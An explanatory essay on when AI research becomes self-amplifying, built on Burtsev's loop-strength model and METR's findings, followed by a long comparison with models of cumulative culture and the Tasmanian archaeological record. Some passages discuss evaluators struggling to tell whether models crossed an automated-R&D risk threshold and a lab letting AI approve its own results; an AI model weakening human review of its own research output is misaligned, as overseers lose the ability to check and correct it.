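The loop strength is the gain that comes back through better AI divided by the rate at which research gets harder. It is 0.75 in the first example and 1.25 in the last. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper say that the effect of capability on algorithmic progress, s, is the most uncertain relationship in the model, and they call their first attempt to estimate it "very loose".

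### What happens to a small lead

Burtsev reaches a nearly identical condition by asking whether a small improvement grows or fades. Imagine two identical laboratories, one of which finds an extra improvement. Its better AI speeds up its later research, which widens its lead. But it has also used up an easy discovery sooner, so its next steps are harder, which narrows the lead. Loop strength, R, compares the two effects:

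R = χ × a / σ

The recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. Operational closure, χ (chi), is the share of that gain that reaches the next generation of systems. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is how quickly research productivity falls as the easy discoveries run out. The lead grows if R is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

Burtsev measures research ability by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale, so every halving of cost counts the same. If this measure is the logarithm of A, then σ equals 1 − d, χ × a equals s × c, and the two conditions are identical.

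Operational closure can fall as AI does more of the work, for instance if results arrive faster than anyone can review them. A laboratory could therefore raise R above one by improving its review process, without changing the AI.

More chips or staff do not change R in the basic model. They help a laboratory find improvements sooner, but they also use up the easy discoveries sooner, and the two effects cancel in the ratio. Burtsev allows, however, that more computing power does change the loop if it lets more results through the checks or shortens the development cycle.

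The length of that cycle limits how fast a lead can grow. Burtsev's delay, τ (tau), is the time between an improvement in AI and its effect on later research. However much research a laboratory does, its lead can grow by at most a factor of R, the loop strength, in each cycle. At a loop strength of 1.1, a lead takes at least 7.3 cycles to double, or about 3.6 years with half-year cycles. The same limit applies to the pace of progress. At the slow pace where Burtsev's simulations begin, doubling would take about 87 years.

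*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this delay the generation time and suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report it. It describes a plausible path on which AI shortens the cycle from human to machine speed, and progress accelerates while the cycle shrinks. But some steps will always take time. If the cycle can't get any shorter and each cycle adds the same percentage gain, growth becomes exponential, at a rate much higher than before but no longer rising.

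Self-amplification can also end because research gets too hard. Burtsev assumes that each line of research has a limit and that σ rises without bound as ability approaches it, so R must eventually fall below one. A new architecture or a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and push R back up. AI progress could then go through several bursts of self-amplification separated by slower periods.

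### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

More chips and staff speed up research without changing R, so progress can be fast in a system that is not self-amplifying. In Burtsev's model without feedback, AI reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Doubling the underlying pace of research cuts these times to 12 and 48 years. If the pace is not doubled but feedback is just strong enough for R to pass one, the times are 12.9 and 24.7 years. The system without feedback reaches AGI slightly earlier, so an observer who compared only the AGI dates would wrongly pick it as the self-amplifying one. It then takes another 36 years to reach superintelligence, while the system with feedback takes about 12.

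Real measurements have the same ambiguity. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. This is good evidence that the loop exists and already matters, but it doesn't show that loop strength is above one, because a loop strength of 0.5 would double the total gain from an outside improvement. To find R, METR would need to know how much each gain in AI ability adds to the next.

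Even fully automating R&D might speed up progress once without causing it to keep accelerating. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models overstate how much research can happen at the same time. In his example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must wait for others. AI systems doing research would face similar limits, since some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and a million copies may duplicate one another's work.

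In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast the tools for dividing and combining research improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual threshold condition, R > 1, still applies. If they improve more slowly, the acceleration may take longer, or automation may only lift growth to a higher steady rate. This is a reason not to rely on that condition alone, since it normally assumes that each doubling of researchers brings the same proportional gain.

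A large one-off speed-up could be dangerous even if the loop never passed a threshold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a case in which progress is ten times faster, so that a decade of human-only research happens every year. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond.

### Several laboratories together

Loop strength can be below one in every laboratory and above one for the field as a whole. Suppose two laboratories each have a loop strength of 0.7, so that their gains would fade if they worked alone, but each also gains 0.4 units from every one-unit gain at the other, by reading the other's papers, hiring its staff or using its tools. If both gain one unit, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next round, and the gains keep growing.

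For laboratories of unequal strength, Burtsev arranges these numbers in a matrix, with a row for each laboratory that receives gains and a column for each that supplies them. The network's loop strength is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the fastest-growing mix of gains multiplies each round.

Burtsev compares three closed laboratories, which share little, with three open ones, which share a lot. The strongest closed laboratory starts with a loop strength of exactly one, while all the open ones start below one and put in 20 percent less effort than the closed ones. Yet the open group gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed group. Burtsev chose these strengths for illustration, so the times are no guide to real policy. But a company could correctly measure its own loop as well below one and still be part of a self-amplifying field.

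Other loops can add up in the same way. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that such loops can lift the total above one when the research loop alone falls short. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds something similar for linked fields of research. In its simulation, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, a point at which modelled growth becomes infinite, within six years. That example still automates software research completely, so it doesn't show that small contributions everywhere would be enough.

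### The simulated crossings

Burtsev simulates four strengths of feedback by changing only the recursive gain, a. His ability scale runs from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of the current line of research. He puts AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, starts the simulation in 2026, and assumes each cycle takes half a year. The loop strengths in the table follow from his formula.

| Scenario | Recursive gain a | Loop strength at the start | Highest loop strength | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
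|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Just above the threshold | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Strong feedback | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

Only the middle scenario starts below the threshold and then crosses it. At first, half of the potential gain gets through and the hardening rate is 2, so loop strength is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. As AI ability rises to 0.2, the share that gets through rises to 0.88 and the hardening rate to 2.5, so loop strength becomes 3 × 0.88 / 2.5 = 1.06.

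Working through Burtsev's equations year by year gives a loop strength above one from about the third year to the eighth, well before AGI. The pace of progress changes by only about one percent in that time. Rising difficulty alone would have halved the pace by the end of the period, but feedback almost exactly offsets it. An observer would see the cost of research tasks fall by roughly the same percentage every year, with no visible change when loop strength rises above one or falls back below it.

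In the strong-feedback case, progress does jump, but only after the loop has been well above the threshold for years. Loop strength is 3.75 from the first day, yet the pace of progress takes about 2.7 years to double. By the time AI reaches AGI, progress is about twelve times as fast as at the start, and superintelligence follows less than half a year later.

Burtsev chose the values behind these numbers to produce different kinds of behaviour, so the numbers are not forecasts. He writes that no direct estimates yet exist for the recursive gain, for how quickly research hardens or for how quickly operational closure rises. He took the 24-year baseline from surveys of when experts expect AGI. Those experts probably assumed that AI would help with research, so adding feedback to the baseline may count that help twice.

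The lack of a visible jump also depends on Burtsev's assumption that operational closure rises smoothly. If a company suddenly let AI approve its own results, or if AI acquired research judgement all at once, loop strength could leap from well below one to well above it. The change would then be much easier to notice, as proponents of a sharp threshold expect. Burtsev's simulations show that the threshold can be crossed without a visible jump, but they don't provide evidence that a real crossing would happen this way.

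A shortage of chips could also hide a crossing. In another simulation, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the available computing power grows by about 28 percent a year. If only twice as much as AGI needs is available when the software is ready, the step to superintelligence takes nearly 16 years instead of 12. But the assumed growth is much slower than the recent rate of about 3.3-fold a year. At that recent rate, computing power would grow by the missing factor of 50 in a little over three years, and the shortage would cause no delay.

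### Whether an invisible threshold matters to a forecaster

A small change to Burtsev's middle scenario suggests that crossing the threshold has little effect on when AGI and superintelligence arrive. If the recursive gain is 2.8 instead of 3, loop strength peaks at 0.99 and never reaches the threshold. AGI then arrives after about 13.4 years instead of 12.9, and superintelligence after about 26.6 instead of 24.7.

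How far loop strength rises matters much more than when it passes 1. Raising the gain from 3 to 15 shortens the time between AGI and superintelligence from about 12 years to less than half a year. Forecasters should therefore estimate loop strength and its direction, even roughly, rather than look for the moment of crossing. An estimate that rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in two years would be more worrying than one that had stayed at 1.02 for five years.

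The threshold would matter more if a shortage of electricity or money halted the growth of computing power. Progress would then slow if the loop strength were below one, but could keep accelerating if it were above one. The recent trend comes from years when staff and chips were growing fast, so a forecaster who extrapolated it would not know which to expect.

A measured loop strength above one also doesn't establish how growth will continue. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the eventual shape of growth depends on returns at every later level of ability, including levels nobody has reached. A measurement above one is some evidence for an explosion, and a measurement below one is some evidence against it, but returns could later strengthen or weaken.

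Even when a company has defined a threshold for itself, evaluators struggle to tell whether its models have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had access to a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data. Someone with only public benchmark scores would have even less chance of noticing that loop strength had passed 1.

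### What a single number for capability hides

Both models treat research ability as one number, so the problem of scale that Chalmers raised about intelligence applies to them too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear when measured in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

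Cunningham and colleagues' condition avoids part of this problem. Squaring every capability score would double c and halve s, leaving s × c unchanged. Algorithmic efficiency also has a natural unit, computation. Researchers can therefore use the condition to determine whether algorithmic progress is accelerating, even without an agreed scale of intelligence. However, it still assumes that a single number captures what makes AI useful for research.

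Broad capabilities can fall behind the narrow ones that improve algorithms, as the same sum shows. Suppose d + s × c is 1.2, but each one percent rise in efficiency weakens efficiency's effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call this change a superelasticity and add it to the sum. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so their growth slows even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

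Benchmark scores suggest that a single number works fairly well for comparing today's models. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Individual benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. The correlations are high partly because the index includes these same benchmarks and because newer models trained with more computing power tend to do better on all of them.

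Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component in the scores and a much smaller second one that barely stands out from noise. Models that rank high on the second component are good at agentic tasks, in which AI works through many steps on its own, but weak at vision and perhaps at mathematics. This component could still matter for the loop, because running experiments is agentic work and rarely requires recognising images. Two models with the same index score could therefore contribute quite different amounts to research. If companies began to train mainly for agentic work, research could speed up while the index rose no faster than before, and a forecaster relying on the index would miss the reason.

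## When models of cumulative culture take off

Burtsev's simulations cross the threshold without a visible jump because he assumes that everything affecting the loop changes smoothly. Models of cumulative culture show that smooth change can also lead to a true jump. Most describe how knowledge passes from one generation to the next, and have a point at which it stops shrinking and starts growing. In some, culture then rises gradually from zero. In others, a population has two stable states under the same conditions, one with little culture and one with much more, and can jump from one to the other.

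### Whether a single trait survives

*One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) models a single trait, such as knowing how to crack a nut. Each member of a new generation tries to learn it from n randomly chosen members of the previous one, called cultural parents. If transmission fidelity is p and a share x of the older generation has the trait, each attempt succeeds with probability px, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − px)ⁿ. The share in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − px)ⁿ.

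While the trait is rare, each person who has it passes it on to pn learners on average, so pn plays the same role as loop strength. The trait persists if pn is above one and dies out otherwise. With a fidelity p of 0.4 and two cultural parents, pn is 0.8 and the population loses the trait. With three cultural parents, pn is 1.2 and the share of people with the trait settles at the x that solves x = 1 − (1 − 0.4x)³, about 44 percent. The table shows results for three cultural parents at other levels of fidelity.

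| Fidelity | Change per generation while the trait is rare | Share of people who have it in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | −1% | 0 |
| 0.34 | +2% | 6% |
| 0.35 | +5% | 14% |
| 0.40 | +20% | 44% |
| 0.50 | +50% | 76% |

The long-run share of people with the trait rises steeply above the threshold, but it doesn't jump. As the trait spreads, more learners acquire it from several people at once, so each person who has it adds fewer new people. The feedback is strongest at the start and weakens until the share stops growing.

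With one cultural parent, the trait always declines, because the fidelity, p, is below one. Even at a fidelity of 0.9, the share of people with the trait falls to 35 percent of its original level after ten generations. Repeated attempts slow the decline but can't stop it, since nobody can learn the trait from someone who lacks it. A useful trait could survive if it kept people alive longer to teach it, but at a fidelity of 0.9 it would have to lengthen survival by more than 11 percent to persist at all, and by 111 percent to stay in nine people out of ten.

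Chance also matters in a small population. A new invention is often lost when its inventor dies, and even an established trait eventually disappears through bad luck. But the expected lifetime of a trait rises so steeply with fidelity that a small improvement can make short-lived traits "virtually immortal". An archaeologist who counted surviving traits might therefore see a much sharper change than the one in the table.

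### Whether a whole repertoire grows

*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates many traits at once. A population starts with two of ten simple traits. At each of the simulation's 5,000 events, people invent another of the ten, combine two traits they already have, modify one, or lose one. The loss rate stands in for fidelity, because traits last longer when people copy them accurately.

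Lewis and Laland varied the probabilities of the four events and scored the resulting cultures on the number, complexity and usefulness of their traits. Taken alone, the loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in the score, combination 30 percent and modification 10 percent. Invention from scratch had no significant effect. These figures overlap because the four probabilities always added to one, so a lower loss rate also meant more creative events. When Lewis and Laland varied the rates independently, loss still mattered most, but modification had a larger effect than combination. The evidence that fidelity matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the creative processes.

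Cumulative culture developed only at loss rates of 0.5 or less, and its richness jumped sharply between 0.5 and 0.4. Lewis and Laland take this as a sign of a minimum threshold of fidelity. The jump may largely come from testing the loss rate in steps of 0.1. Once people know all ten simple traits, invention adds nothing, and the repertoire keeps growing only if combination and modification together outpace loss. If invention makes up 10 percent of events, gains and losses balance at a loss rate of 0.45. At 0.44 the repertoire gains roughly two traits per hundred events, and at 0.40 roughly ten. The growth rate therefore rises smoothly as the loss rate falls, but over thousands of events a small difference in growth rate produces a large difference in the repertoire's size.

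The same sum explains why two of their examples turn out differently, though both have a loss rate of 0.4. In one, combination and modification total 0.3, and the number of traits levels off. In the other, they total 0.5, and the number of traits grows exponentially if events become more frequent as the repertoire expands. People in the second example build more on what they already know and spend less effort on starting afresh.

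By design, nobody in the model can invent a complex trait in one step. This may partly explain why invention hardly matters in it, though Lewis and Laland note that there is little evidence that people create complex traits from scratch. The limit of ten simple traits seems less important, since a larger number gave similar results.

### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, developed a model of skill to explain why people in Tasmania had lost several useful tools. In each generation, N learners all copy the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, but results vary, and a few learners may surpass the person they copied. The spread of results is β. The average skill of the population then changes in each generation by

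−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Larger populations do better because, with more attempts, the best copy is likely to be better.

Skill holds steady when ln N equals α/β − 0.577. The critical population is about 616 learners if α is seven times β, and about 1,670 if it is eight times β. Each increase of one in α/β multiplies the critical population by about 2.7, so a shrinking population loses its hardest skills first.

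This threshold separates indefinite decline from indefinite growth, but skill changes slowly near it. With a ratio of seven, a population of 600 loses 0.026β per generation and takes nearly forty generations to lose β. A population of 100 loses 1.8β in a single generation. Above the threshold, skill grows by the same amount in every generation rather than amplifying itself, because greater skill does not make people better learners or increase their number.

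### Why some take-offs are true jumps

Changing one assumption in Enquist and colleagues' model turns its smooth threshold into a jump. Suppose each learner watches five people and masters the trait only after learning successfully from two of them. A rare trait then dies out even at high fidelity, because few learners meet two people who have it. At a fidelity of 0.8, the model has two stable outcomes. The trait disappears if fewer than about 23 percent of people have it at the start, and spreads to 99 percent if more do.

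Gradual change can then have a sudden effect. If fidelity slowly falls from 0.8, about 78 percent of people still have the trait at 0.61, but at 0.60 the population loses it. Raising fidelity back to 0.8 doesn't restore the trait, because one person who rediscovers it can't pass it on alone. In the original model, the share of people with the trait would shrink gradually to zero, and a single rediscovery could spread once fidelity had recovered.

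*Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) finds two stable states in the evolution of imitation. In its model, anyone may work out a useful skill alone. Imitators can also learn it by watching someone from the previous generation, but the ability to imitate carries a fixed disadvantage, such as having to maintain extra brain tissue. The environment occasionally changes and makes the old skill useless.

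Suppose the skill is worth 1 unit, people have a 5 percent chance of working it out alone, and the environment changes in 2 percent of generations. Learning from others takes as much effort as learning alone. A lone imitator who watches one person has only a 5 percent chance of seeing the skill. After allowing for environmental change and the chance of working out the skill alone, the ability to imitate is worth 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.047. If everyone imitates, the skill spreads over generations until an average of 72 percent of people have it, and the ability to imitate is then worth about 0.67.

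If the ability costs between 0.047 and 0.67, imitation can't spread while it is rare but persists once it is common. At a cost of 0.1, the tipping point comes when 57 percent of people imitate. Boyd and Richerson call this start-up barrier an "adaptive valley" because imitators do worse than everyone else until they become common.

The barrier could produce a jump if the cost of imitation fell slowly. Nothing would change until the cost dropped below 0.047. Imitators would then take over, and the average share of people with the skill would rise from 5 to 72 percent. Imitation would survive even if the cost later returned to 0.1. The takeover might still take many generations because natural selection works slowly, so a jump between stable states can look gradual to someone living through it.

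Boyd and Richerson find the same barrier in a second model, in which people improve a behaviour in small steps. A lone imitator can copy only as much improvement as people make in one lifetime, while a member of an imitating population inherits the work of many generations. Boyd and Richerson suggest that the abilities needed for imitation first evolved for another purpose. For instance, understanding what others believe and want may have helped our ancestors predict how members of their group would behave.

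The height of the barrier depends on how many people an imitator watches. In the example with a cost of 0.1, watching three people instead of one removes the barrier, because the chance of seeing the skill rises from 5 to 14 percent. *Conditions that favour cumulative cultural evolution* (2024), a conference talk that extends the model, reports that in an infinitely large population the start-up problem exists only if learners observe few enough people, but in finite populations it persists even when they observe more. The rarity of cumulative culture does not prove that such a barrier exists. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests that accurate copying may be rare simply because it evolves under stricter or less common conditions than cruder forms of social learning.

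*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) adds brain size and group size to the feedback. Larger brains have drawbacks but can hold more knowledge, which helps individuals survive and allows groups to grow. Larger groups have more knowledge worth copying, which favours better social learners with still larger brains. Most of the simulations start with individuals who learn only by themselves, and run for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years of human evolution.

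Individuals come to rely more on social learning only if copying is accurate enough compared with what they can work out alone. Somebody also has to produce the first knowledge worth copying. Muthukrishna and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, and it resembles Boyd and Richerson's start-up barrier. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the start somewhat harder still for social learners, who risk missing a second round of learning.

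In their model, a species may also get past the barrier if individuals who learn by themselves first evolve larger brains and build up a stock of knowledge, which makes copying worthwhile. The process can also reverse. A species that relies heavily on social learning needs accurate copying and plenty of knowledge to sustain its large brains, and losing either would favour smaller ones.

### Why growth may stop

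Henrich's formula assumes that copying errors stay the same however advanced a skill becomes. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, makes them grow in proportion to the skill. If z is the level of skill, the loss per generation becomes αz, and skill settles at

z = (β/α)(0.577 + ln N)

With Mesoudi's values of 0.2 for α and 0.05 for β, skill reaches a ceiling of about 1.3 with 100 learners and about 1.9 with 1,000, so ten times as many people raise the ceiling by only 44 percent. Mesoudi's model also has no critical population size. In Henrich's version, skill would decline endlessly in a population below about 31 learners, whereas in Mesoudi's it settles at a lower level.

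Mesoudi also simulates individuals with a limited amount of lifetime effort. Each has 1,000 units, copying a trait takes 5, and trying to discover a new one takes 10. Copying 198 traits uses all but enough effort for one attempt at discovery, so accumulation stops at about that point. He cites evidence that learning also takes longer outside the simulation as knowledge grows. The age at which scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major advance rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000.

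Knowledge can also make learning easier, as printing and new laboratory methods did. When Mesoudi lets the effort needed to learn each trait fall as culture becomes more complex, complexity grows slowly at first, then takes off, and finally levels off. The take-off is self-amplifying because each advance makes the next one easier. It happens only if learners copy the best traits or the most successful people, not if they copy at random. Growth ends because Mesoudi doesn't let the effort per trait fall below one unit, at which point a learner could acquire about a thousand traits with the same total effort. Without this minimum, learning would eventually take no effort and growth would never stop. The model therefore shows how a take-off can happen, but it assumes the level at which growth ends.

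Copying errors can also limit how complex a culture becomes. Andersson (2013), in *Fidelity and the Emergence of Stable and Cumulative Sociotechnical Systems*, treats a skill as a set of parts that a learner must all get right. Small errors compound, as they do in a long research project. People who learn each part correctly 95 percent of the time learn a 20-part skill correctly only 36 percent of the time. By Andersson's formula, raising accuracy per part from 95 to 99 percent would increase the greatest complexity a population can maintain about fivefold.

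In his simulations, learners prefer to copy people with more complex skills, which pushes complexity past this sustainable ceiling. Fewer and fewer learners then succeed, until nobody is left to teach the skill and it vanishes. Higher fidelity raises the ceiling but doesn't prevent these crashes. They stop if failed attempts leave people with a simpler version that still works, even if this happens only 5 percent of the time. A culture can therefore grow for a long time and still lose what it has gained.

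*Fidelity and the Speed of the Treadmill* (Andersson and Törnberg, 2016) combines this kind of error with Henrich's population effect. In its model, the average loss in copying grows exponentially with complexity, while each additional learner helps less than the one before. In the simplest case, all learners are equally accurate and copy the most skilled person. With a fidelity of 0.95 for each unit of complexity, 25 learners can then sustain about 21 units and 500 learners about 27. Raising fidelity to 0.97 would let 25 learners sustain about 36. In the full simulations, population size has little effect beyond a few tens of people.

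If Andersson and Törnberg are right, Henrich's critical populations of several hundred or more are too high. Their model also suggests that accumulation could become open-ended if people used some of what they had learned to improve fidelity, for instance by developing better ways of teaching. Higher fidelity would raise the ceiling and make room for further improvements.

### Growth in bursts

In a model that Kolodny and colleagues published in 2015, culture can change the size of the population. Larger populations innovate more and lose fewer traits, and a few rare innovations, such as a new source of food, allow the population to grow. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* sets out these assumptions and extends the model to several populations.

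A simple version shows why this can lead to bursts. Suppose the number of new tools per generation is proportional to the population, and the chance of losing any given tool is inversely proportional to the population. If the population doubles, it gains tools twice as fast and loses each one half as often, so it can keep four times as many. A discovery that doubles the food supply, and with it the population, sets off a burst of innovation followed by a new plateau.

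A larger population also makes the next such discovery sooner. If the first takes 1,000 years and later ones are no harder to find, the second takes 500 years and the third 250. These intervals shrink just as the doubling times do in Eth and Davidson's accelerating case, although an observer on any of the plateaus would see little progress. If each discovery instead took twice as much total human effort as the one before, discoveries would come every 1,000 years.

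A 2016 follow-up, *Game-Changing Innovations*, notes that the stone tool record also contains smaller bursts within its long quiet periods. It proposes that culture can cause abrupt shifts by changing the conditions of its own evolution, without any change in climate or the human brain. In the simulations of *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, stronger connections between populations can also cause large bursts of innovation. A sudden rise in a cultural record is therefore weak evidence of a threshold, and the same is true of a sudden rise in AI progress.

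### Smooth thresholds, jumps and ceilings

The table sorts the models by their behaviour and the assumption mainly responsible for it.

| Model | Behaviour | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Enquist and colleagues | Smooth threshold | Feedback is strongest while the trait is rare |
| Lewis and Laland | Smooth threshold in the growth rate | Creation and loss happen at fixed rates |
| Henrich | Smooth threshold in the growth rate | Copying errors do not depend on the level of skill |
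| Boyd and Richerson | True jump | Imitation has a fixed cost, and pays better the more people imitate |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues | Self-amplifying take-off that is hard to start | More knowledge favours larger brains and groups, which can hold more knowledge |
| Mesoudi | Ceiling, sometimes after a take-off | Learners have limited time and ever more to learn |
| Andersson and Törnberg | Ceiling | Errors rise exponentially with complexity |
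| Kolodny and colleagues | Bursts | Rare discoveries enlarge the population |

Growth accelerates in only some of these models. In those models, existing culture improves the process that produces more of it, by making learning easier, enlarging the population or providing more traits to combine. A population can pass a threshold without any of these effects, as it does in Henrich's model.

Small trials are also a poor guide to what would happen at a larger scale if there are two stable states. In Enquist and colleagues' model, a trait that would last once widely known also tends to spread when only a few people know it, barring bad luck. In Boyd and Richerson's model, however, a few imitators fail under conditions in which a whole population of imitators would thrive. If AI research has a start-up barrier of this kind, disappointing results from a few AI systems doing research among people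 would be weak evidence about how a laboratory staffed mostly by AI would perform.

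## What archaeology and experiments show about cultural growth and loss

Tasmania is the usual test of whether culture collapses below a threshold. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea covered the land route between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The islanders, now 200 kilometres from the mainland, had no contact with it for some ten thousand years. Within a fairly short time they had far fewer people to learn from, so their tools should show how quickly cultural loss followed.

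### What Tasmania lost

Henrich reports that the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items when Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century. Men hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all the same tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians had probably lost bone tools, warm clothing, nets, barbed spears and tools with handles, though he allows that they may never have had some of them.

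Bone tools left the clearest record. Tasmanians were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool about 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also disappeared. They are common in deposits from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, when fish may have supplied a fifth of the islanders' meat, but absent from the whole island by 3,800 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

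Henrich argues that isolation left Tasmania with perhaps 800 learners, too few to maintain its hardest skills but enough to keep making stone tools. The isolation was fairly abrupt, but the loss was slow. Tasmanians were still making bone tools more than 6,000 years, or about 250 generations, after the land bridge disappeared.

Bone tools disappeared more slowly than his equation suggests. If a skill needs twice as many learners as the island had, average skill should fall each generation by about 0.7 times the usual spread in learners' results. That would ruin almost any skill within a few centuries. Either bone tools were only slightly too hard to maintain, or people learned differently than the equation assumes, or something else ended the tools' use.

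### The dispute over the cause

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, doubt that the islanders lost much. The only type of artefact they are sure the islanders stopped making is the bone point, which took a few simple actions to make, such as breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The islanders kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. This is a serious objection, because Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first.

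In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues leave the Tasmanian finds to a separate paper, but they argue that critics should consider the whole set of skills to which bone tools belonged. Henrich had already suggested a link with making warm clothing. Wear marks on old bone tools suggest that people used some of them for this, so the bone points may have been the simplest part of a difficult craft. Clothing rots, so this is hard to check.

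The evidence that the islanders once fished is also open to doubt. The archaeologist Everett Bassett has argued that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered there. Henrich replies that later layers still contain seal bones but no fish bones. He adds that it would be just as puzzling if the islanders had never fished, because people on other cold coasts did. That may be so, but if they never fished, then fishing is not an example of a lost skill.

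Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave things up for good reasons. Grease and ochre on the skin may have protected them from the cold better than clothing, and seals and seabirds may have made fish unnecessary. Henrich tests this by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which lies ten degrees further south and has a similar climate. People there ate much the same animals, but they also caught fish with nets and barbed spears, hunted with bows, and wore sewn capes and moccasins. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they exchanged techniques with larger groups to the north.

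The comparison makes climate alone an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence that population size was the cause, because any two places differ in many ways. Like the Tasmanians, the Tiwi were isolated. About 5,500 of them lived on two tropical islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland. They tied with the Tasmanians for last place in a ranking of 23 foraging groups by the complexity of their food-getting tools.

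Vaesen and colleagues also doubt the model's assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people copy only their parents, or always copy the most common behaviour, larger populations are no more skilful. Henrich and colleagues reply that the 2004 paper already allowed for learning from parents. If learners copy the best person only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, the critical population stays the same and skill changes a tenth as fast.

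Their argument is stronger. The Aka, foragers of the Congo Basin, report learning most skills from a parent, but boys and young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. Occasional copying of experts would also help explain why the decline in Tasmania was slow, because a loss that would otherwise take 500 years would take 5,000. But this copying would not explain why the islanders lost bone points and kept baskets.

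Useful skills have also disappeared outside Tasmania. In 1912, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that people in the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, could no longer build seaworthy canoes and relied on bamboo rafts too flimsy for travel beyond their own islands. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands had also stopped making canoes, but by the mid-nineteenth century people on the largest island were gradually relearning the craft, though their new canoes were still cruder than the old ones. This slow recovery fits a smooth threshold better than it fits the models with two stable states, in which a rare skill fails to spread, but the islanders may have had outside help.

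### Population size and the complexity of tools

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. The sea limited contact between these groups. Kline and Boyd measured a tool's complexity by counting its parts. In examples from the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef had one part and a baited bamboo crab trap had 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more parts per tool.

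Collard and colleagues (2013) reached a similar result in a larger study, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which examined 40 small-scale farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 percent of the variation in their total number of parts. The standardised effects were 0.52 and 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. Population size remained the only significant factor when the researchers accounted for the risk that food supplies would fail.

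Among foragers, the link mostly disappears. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, and only the two just described supported it. Four of the others linked complex tools only to environmental risk, and a fifth linked them to both risk and how often people moved. One possible reason is that people whose food supply is unreliable need more specialised tools, whatever the size of their population.

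Henrich and colleagues dispute the count. They say three of the six negative studies use the same or very similar data and another contains no test at all, which would leave about three independent results. They also list eight studies that Vaesen and colleagues left out, on subjects including languages, innovation in cities and other primates. Their main objection is that the negative studies used census figures. The theory depends on how many people share information, and a small band on a continent may learn from many neighbouring bands.

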